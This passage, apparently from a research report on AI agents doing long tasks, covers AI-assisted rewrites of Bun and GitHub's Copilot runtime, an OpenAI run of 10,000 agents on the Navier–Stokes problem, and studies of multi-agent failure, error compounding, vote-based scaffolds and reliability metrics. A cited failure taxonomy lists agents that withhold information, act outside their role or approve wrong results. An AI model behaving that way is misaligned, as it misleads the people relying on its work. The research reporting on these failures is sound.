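The most important safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million individual checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Before accepting the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that all of them passed. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which his team has since fixed. In one, an agent had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the program worked in the versions developers use for testing but failed in the one users received.

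Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program.

In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely argues that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without being sure of the result. Sumner was such an engineer. He decided that the port should follow the old code closely instead of improving it, watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when the same mistake kept appearing. His agents also had an easier goal than Cursor's, because the old version of Bun defined almost everything the new one should do. Cursor's agents had to work out much of what the browser should do from a short and sometimes vague request.

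GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the new version at 800,000 lines and writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code connecting the old and new parts. GitHub wrote such code so that it could keep releasing new versions during the rewrite, which took about 14.5 weeks according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The code went through automated tests and human review in 128 batches. If these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on the tests. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, as Jovanović (2026)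 notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but that price excludes the time people spent supervising and reviewing the work.

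## Ten thousand agents on one problem: the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, and they solved it within four days. Agents that write a program together can run its tests to find out what is still broken, but an open problem in mathematics has no such tests. OpenAI has described in outline how it organised the agents. It has published no run with fewer agents, so the evidence on whether using more of them helps comes mainly from controlled studies of much smaller teams.

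### The problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The short equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a singularity or blow-up.

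The prize problem has four versions, A to D, and a proof of any one settles it. A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D state that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents proved C and D, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

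Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was not smooth. The agents still needed a construction that kept the force smooth.

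### How OpenAI organised the agents

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few other hard ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of varying size and could message other agents in their group. Separate groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof that flows stay smooth (A and B) while others looked for a breakdown (C and D), so nobody had to guess the right answer in advance.

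OpenAI also included some problems it considered easier, such as whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler proof into their prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

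The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among those first ones, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 hours.

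GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it. Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

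### What the totals imply

In the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, most of the agents' output went into their own work rather than communication. The true averages per agent are probably lower, because the totals seem to include other groups, and some agents may have replaced others during the run.

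Thirteen million tokens would fill a million-token context window 13 times, so the scaffold must have restarted the agents or shortened their histories, unless the internal model has a far larger window. OpenAI does not explain how the agents kept track of their work.

The scaffold must also have limited which agents received each message. If every agent had received all 2.7 million messages, each would have had to read 270 million tokens, even at only 100 tokens per message. If each message had gone to a single agent, the messages could have connected at most 2.7 million of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of agents, or about 5%. Most of the useful information therefore had to reach an agent through a few others or through some shared record. OpenAI has not published how this worked.

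Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine.

### What people decided and what agents decided

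People chose the problems, assigned versions of them to separate groups, and decided when to move agents from one problem to another. They also decided to include the Euler solution in the prompts, replace the model, and merge the groups' insights. Codex did the merging, so software helped select which ideas to pass on, but people chose when to merge and used the results to guide the groups.

Besides working out the mathematics, the agents had to choose what to read, what to compute and what to tell the others in their group. OpenAI does not say whether the groups had leaders, how they divided the proof into parts, or how they concluded that it was complete.

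The redirection after the Euler result may have mattered most, because it moved the agents from several problems to one and gave them a closely related problem that was already solved. The run therefore shows that a very large group of agents can produce a major proof when people redirect it every day or so, but not that the group could have chosen its own direction over those four days.

### Did it take 10,000 agents?

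The Navier–Stokes proof used about 100 times as many agents as the Euler proof. These agents also had the Euler solution, the insights of other groups and a better version of the model. Without a run that changed only the number of agents, nobody can tell how much the increase contributed.

Nor does success show that the agents gained much from cooperating. Suppose 10,000 agents worked entirely alone and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

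1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Running many agents at once saved time. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. A single agent might have needed far fewer tokens, since it would not have duplicated other agents' work, but it might also have followed one bad idea and never finished.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge worked differently and proved a stronger result, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and had the proof formalised in Lean. They computed an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

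Two mathematicians thus directed AI to an even better result, as far as is known without a group of 10,000 agents. But they took longer. By September they had already spent almost a year on related problems, according to Willison, and by November they knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Tao doesn't give the number of agents or tokens they used, so their work cannot serve as the missing small run.

The Euler results allow a more direct comparison because both teams answered the same question. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published their own proof of blow-up without an outside force, again with heavy AI help, and Tao describes it as readable by humans. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof runs to 166 dense pages. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says the proof "doesn't teach us much" in its present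 form, although he expects it to be useful after serious rewriting. A Lean check tests only whether a proof is correct, so it gives agents no reason to make the proof clear. Carlini's compiler tests have a similar limit. Having people in charge doesn't guarantee clarity either, as Tao writes that the pair's Navier–Stokes paper also needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

### When a team beats a single agent

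A fair test of teamwork must give a single agent the same model, tools and budget as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the scaffold simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between the other agents.

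The results varied enormously with the task. The team columns show the change relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

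On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. On average across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

The records of the runs explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the task among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting. Only the crafting needed an agent, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

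Coordination also used up tokens. The single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Each trial had an average budget of about 4,800 tokens, so a team of four had about 1,200 per agent, including any used for messages. In tests with teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro generally gained little beyond five.

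Kim and colleagues calculated that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and the overhead of coordination remains. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but it is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The term in the formula that produces the threshold was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six benchmarks.

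Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures caused, and are easy to mistake for failure rates. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

On average, each of OpenAI's agents produced about 2,700 times as many tokens as an entire team in this study used on a task. The limit of five to seven agents therefore cannot be extended to the Navier–Stokes run, where a larger group did not mean a smaller token budget for each agent. The contrast between finance and crafting may carry over better. Different groups can look for different ways to prove a theorem, but extra agents help less with the steps of a single argument, because those steps often depend on one another.

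A more recent study used teams of up to 32 agents, but its measure of efficiency, tokens per agent, is less useful. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had agents running on a Kimi K2 model build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, which they call the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising as they added agents. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 480,000 in total, the average would fall to 60,000 even though the total was almost five times as high. Adding an idle agent would also lower the average. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications, so it does not show that eight agents were better than one.

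### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined the records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 records and sorted them into three groups:

- Faults in the system's design include agents that ignore the task's instructions or act outside their role.
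- Misalignment between agents covers cases where one withholds information, ignores another's input, drifts away from the task or fails to ask about an unclear request.
- Faults in verification include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

Misalignment between agents accounted for only about a third of the failures, so better communication alone would leave most of them in place. Cemri and colleagues also improved some of the systems by redesigning them. Their runs used models from around the time of GPT-4o, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. However, later studies have found the same kinds of failure with newer models.

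*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to newer models and found that faults in verification strongly predicted that a run would fail.

More elaborate teams can introduce new failures. In Kim and colleagues' study, coordination errors such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones. With an orchestrator to help, centralised teams were also the least likely to overlook information they had already established.

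*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses individual forecasting questions to describe how a team's structure can shape its mistakes. In one case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a minority out of the correct view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

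Such mistakes are hard to detect from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. Language models used to judge the causes of failure also gave conflicting verdicts, even when they had the correct answer for comparison. A Lean check avoids this problem for a finished proof. OpenAI does not say whether its 10,000 agents also used Lean during the search, or how they recognised the wrong arguments they must have produced.

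## A million-step puzzle solved without an error

One wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, and a long task gives an agent many chances to take one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small, inexpensive model to solve a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The model was far too unreliable to do this alone, so their scaffold, MAKER, requested one move at a time and chose each by a vote among several calls to the model.

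### How errors compound

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. To have an even chance of solving the million-step puzzle, a model could average only about one error in every 1.5 million steps.

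The same formula gives the longest task a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. Each of these gains in accuracy is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a short test, but it makes a task ten times as long feasible.

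The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to real work in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He compared agents to radioactive atoms, which have the same chance of decaying at every moment. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would then complete a quarter of the two-hour tasks and 80% of those that take about 19 minutes.

Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis because later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show a falling risk either. For example, half of all tasks might have steps that never fail, while steps in the other half succeed 98% of the time. The average step would then succeed 99% of the time, but agents would complete 57% of the 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected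 if every step had a 99% chance of success. The risk would also seem to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task, because the runs that survive longest are mostly on the safe tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* reports that failures in business decisions instead become more likely as a run continues.

The formula also leaves out repairs. If an agent caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, steps that were 99% reliable would become 99.9% reliable, and its chance of completing 100 of them would rise from 37% to 90%. Coding agents can make such repairs because failing tests reveal errors. Without an outside check, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks.

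Agents often fail to act even on good evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes.

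### Following a plan is hard enough

An agent can fail at a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by carrying out the right ones badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to choose steps in order to measure execution alone. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

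All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added them. Most errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

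*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a version of the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that MAKER solved. When the models were given the solution method, their accuracy fell with length in a pattern that fits many small random errors rather than a collapse of reasoning.

The errors in Sinha and colleagues' test were not independent, however. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Simulated fund managers showed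 much the same tendency when they kept buying the wrong stocks because they had bought them before.

A single error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added ten to one of its numbers, the model went on counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each message also included the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. A scaffold can supply this count because ordinary software can easily keep it.

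Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong as when every answer was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn more independently.

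Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process at once and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one in every 10,000 steps. Even that low rate would produce more than a hundred errors in a million steps.

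Sinha and colleagues also tried other remedies. Models that wrote out their reasoning had mixed results when asked to check their earlier answers, partly because the checks filled the context window. Limiting the input to the most recent turns considerably helped models that answered directly, since the last total contained everything they needed. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little, since all the answers were based on the same history and an error in it could affect every one.

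### One call for every move

MAKER gives each voter almost no history. Its test puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests that asked for the complete list of moves, leading reasoning models failed beyond five or six disks.

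In MAKER, each call to the model produces one move. Its input contains the rules, a two-sentence strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. The input therefore doesn't grow as the puzzle progresses.

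The scaffold asks for several answers to each step and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. The team first estimated error rates on a sample of moves and used them to choose the model. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini was so much cheaper that it would cost less even with the extra votes. A lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the voting formula, this holds only if the model gets fewer than about one move in 270 wrong.

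The run succeeded on the first reported attempt. One success is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, but the votes on a million separate moves are better evidence. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves kept falling by a large factor each round, as the theory predicted.

### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ split their votes. If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received a votes, it must have received a + k. The probability of that exact sequence of votes is

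pᵃ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ᵃ

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability

(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ × pᵃ

The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on a, so it holds for every possible pair of sequences and therefore for the total chances of a right and a wrong result. Since one side eventually wins,

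chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect 20-disk run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

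The chance of completing all n steps is approximately exp(−n × ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ). For a target success rate t, the required lead is therefore

k ≈ ln(n / ln(1/t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from four votes to five would keep the success rate at 99% for a task of about 104 million steps. A lead of four takes an average of 4.1 votes per step at this accuracy, so the million-step puzzle would need about 4.3 million calls.

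Each vote has to cover a small step. If each call produced 1,000 moves, only one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the scaffold would have to collect very many answers before enough of them matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on every move.

MAKER also never shows one call's answer to another, so a confident mistake cannot sway the other votes, as it can when agents debate. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a more general theory of how splitting up a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors low however long the task is, with MAKER as an example. The theory leaves out debate because the agents' messages can be persuasive and wrong.

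### Discarding suspicious answers

The formula assumes that a mistake in one vote doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain.

The scaffold reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It then listed three legal moves where the instructions said there would be only one, and kept trying to resolve the contradiction until it ran out of space. An earlier version of the software had tried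 to repair badly formatted answers, but discarding them worked better because they often came from confused reasoning. The format check also rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice.

One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model read a peg upside down and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as separate candidates. If the descriptions had matched, the right answer would have taken longer to get ahead.

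### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a single row must swap sides. As in MAKER, they supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The reasoning model o4-mini made few errors on most moves but got some wrong more than half the time. Voting could not correct those errors, and the isolated calls had no way to recover from a wrong move.

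Their method, LEAD, also looks ahead. If the first answers to a step all agree, the scaffold accepts them. Otherwise it asks the model to play out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and counts what each sequence implies for the disputed move. A sequence from the earlier position counts only if it reproduces the move already made. The success rates for o4-mini were:

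| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

A method that had worked for a million moves in one puzzle thus failed within 200 in another. The number of moves was not the main problem, because with GPT-5.2, voting solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter one with 15. The model got the hardest move of the 15-checker puzzle right only half the time when asked for it directly, but always got it right in sequences that began two moves earlier.

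With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used 7 million tokens per solution when looking ahead, compared with 1.5 million when only voting. LEAD can accept a mistake if all the first answers share it, so for the largest puzzles Pushkin and Abbé collected 70 answers per move to make this less likely. They found that different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that a vote among several models might work better.

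The comparison was not entirely fair to MAKER, because it left out the step that discards suspicious answers. The typical mistake was to lose or add a checker in a long row of the same colour. A format check that counted the checkers, like MAKER's check that all 20 disks are present, would probably have caught many of these errors. A scaffold could also leave only the choice of move to the model and update the board in code, but the study did not allow tools.

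### Which tasks fit the method

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the run didn't test whether the system could find one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time made short-sighted choices early on and rarely recovered, even in simple environments with no uncertainty. Agents did considerably better when they compared possible sequences of moves before acting.

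Meyerson and colleagues also tried having the model find the steps itself. In some calls it proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two easier problems, and in others it voted on the proposals. The process then repeated for each part. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all the five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But arithmetic has familiar rules for dividing up a problem, and nobody had such rules for the Navier–Stokes proof, where finding a workable approach was much of the task.

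The puzzle's whole state also fits into three short lists, and nothing changes it between calls. Most agents have less complete information. An email assistant may not have seen the message that makes a deletion a mistake, and a supplier can go out of business while a shopkeeping agent waits for a delivery. Voting does not help when every call lacks the same fact.

Finally, each position has one right answer, which the scaffold can identify by comparing text. Two correct translations of the same program file will rarely match word for word. The rewrite of Bun resembled MAKER's task because it had a written guide and could be divided into files, but it relied on reviewers, a compiler and tests instead of votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. That would make voting possible on more tasks, but this model could also make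 mistakes.

An ordinary program can often do tasks that meet all these conditions, and a few lines of code solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle only to test long execution. The method has more practical value when each step requires a model to understand language but still has a single right answer, such as reading the total from each of a million invoices or assigning insurance claims to categories from a fixed list. Voting could remove most random misreadings, though an ambiguous invoice might cause the same error in every vote. These steps are also largely independent, so one error spoils only one record, and a perfect run matters less than it did in the puzzle.

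## The same long tasks run again and again: measured reliability

MAKER's million-step solution came from a single run, and most of the other projects described so far were also run only once. One success proves that an agent can do a task, but researchers have to repeat the task under the same conditions and count the failures to learn how often it succeeds.

### One success and a row of successes

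Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. Two related measures describe k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = chance that all k attempts succeed = pᵏ

Pass@k suits work such as a mathematical proof, where a checker can pick out the one good attempt, while pass^k suits a company whose agent handles refunds every day. If p is 90%, eight attempts will almost certainly include a success, but all eight will succeed only 43% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as for the steps of a long task, applied to whole runs.

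*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. One has a 60% chance on every task, so its pass^8, the chance of passing a given task eight times in a row, is only 1.7%. The other always completes the same 60% of the tasks, so its pass^8 is 60%. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25% on retail tasks in τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

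A small number of runs can also make an agent look too reliable. If it passes 18 of 20 runs, raising its 90% pass rate to the eighth power gives a 43% chance of passing eight in a row, but this estimate tends to be too high. A better one is the share of all possible groups of eight runs from those 20 that contain no failure, which is 35%. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't replace testing more tasks. In a simulated example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, Milletarì and Kundu show that treating all 400 runs as separate tasks makes the margin of error look about a third of its true size.

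### Tasks of four lengths

Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or longer. Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, and the other added a scratchpad for notes. The study included 23,392 runs.

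With the plain loop, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer ones. Agents also received partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and an agent's score is the total weight of the parts it completes. In one task, the agent has to speed up a program that queries its database too often. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80, although the run is a failure under pass@1.

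The average partial-credit scores differed sharply between fields:

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30 min–2 h | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Human working time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If each call had a 97% chance of being right, an agent would get six calls all right 83% of the time, but twenty only 54% of the time. Results also vary by kind of work at equal length. In *Staying on Task* (2026), which measured length by the amount of text to process, a DeepSeek model scored 96% on arithmetic but 26% on transforming tables, both at 128,000 tokens.

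The software average also includes some very weak models. On software tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 0.5% of its runs, while the four strongest models succeeded in 75% to 82%. The fall to 0.44 is therefore largely due to the weaker models.

Success seems to fall faster than compounding independent errors would predict for some models and tasks, but not for all. Khanal and colleagues argue for the faster decline. They treat a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four short ones, which predicts a 33% success rate for Qwen3 30B; it achieved 22%. But the same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* found that a constant failure rate per step fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

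### Rankings that change with length

Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same success rate on the shortest tasks, at 76% and 75%. On the longest, Qwen succeeded in 34% of its runs and Llama in 55%. A company that chose between them using a short benchmark would not have seen this difference.

The paper's other main example is weaker. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, but its initial lead was one percentage point, with a margin of error of four. In another table, it is already fourth on the shortest tasks. Both tables clearly show its drop to 67% on the longest tasks.

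Khanal and colleagues also found that the four strongest models' results had about 2.5 times as much variance on long tasks as on short ones, which they interpret as a sign of capability. Most of this increase follows from the success rates alone. A yes-or-no result has variance p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, and this is highest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on short tasks to 83% on long ones, which is enough to raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, close to the 2.6 in the paper.

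The study has other limitations. Its main tables report pass@1 and partial credit rather than pass^3, so they show how average success changes with task length but not how often an agent succeeds in all three runs. Three runs are also too few to measure reliability on a single task, since an agent with an 80% chance of success would pass all three about half the time. The researchers tested only open models and expected the leading commercial ones to be more reliable. Their scaffold stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens. If this limit counted the history each time the scaffold sent it, 30 calls averaging 4,000 tokens would have reached it, so some long runs may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

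### Measuring a meltdown

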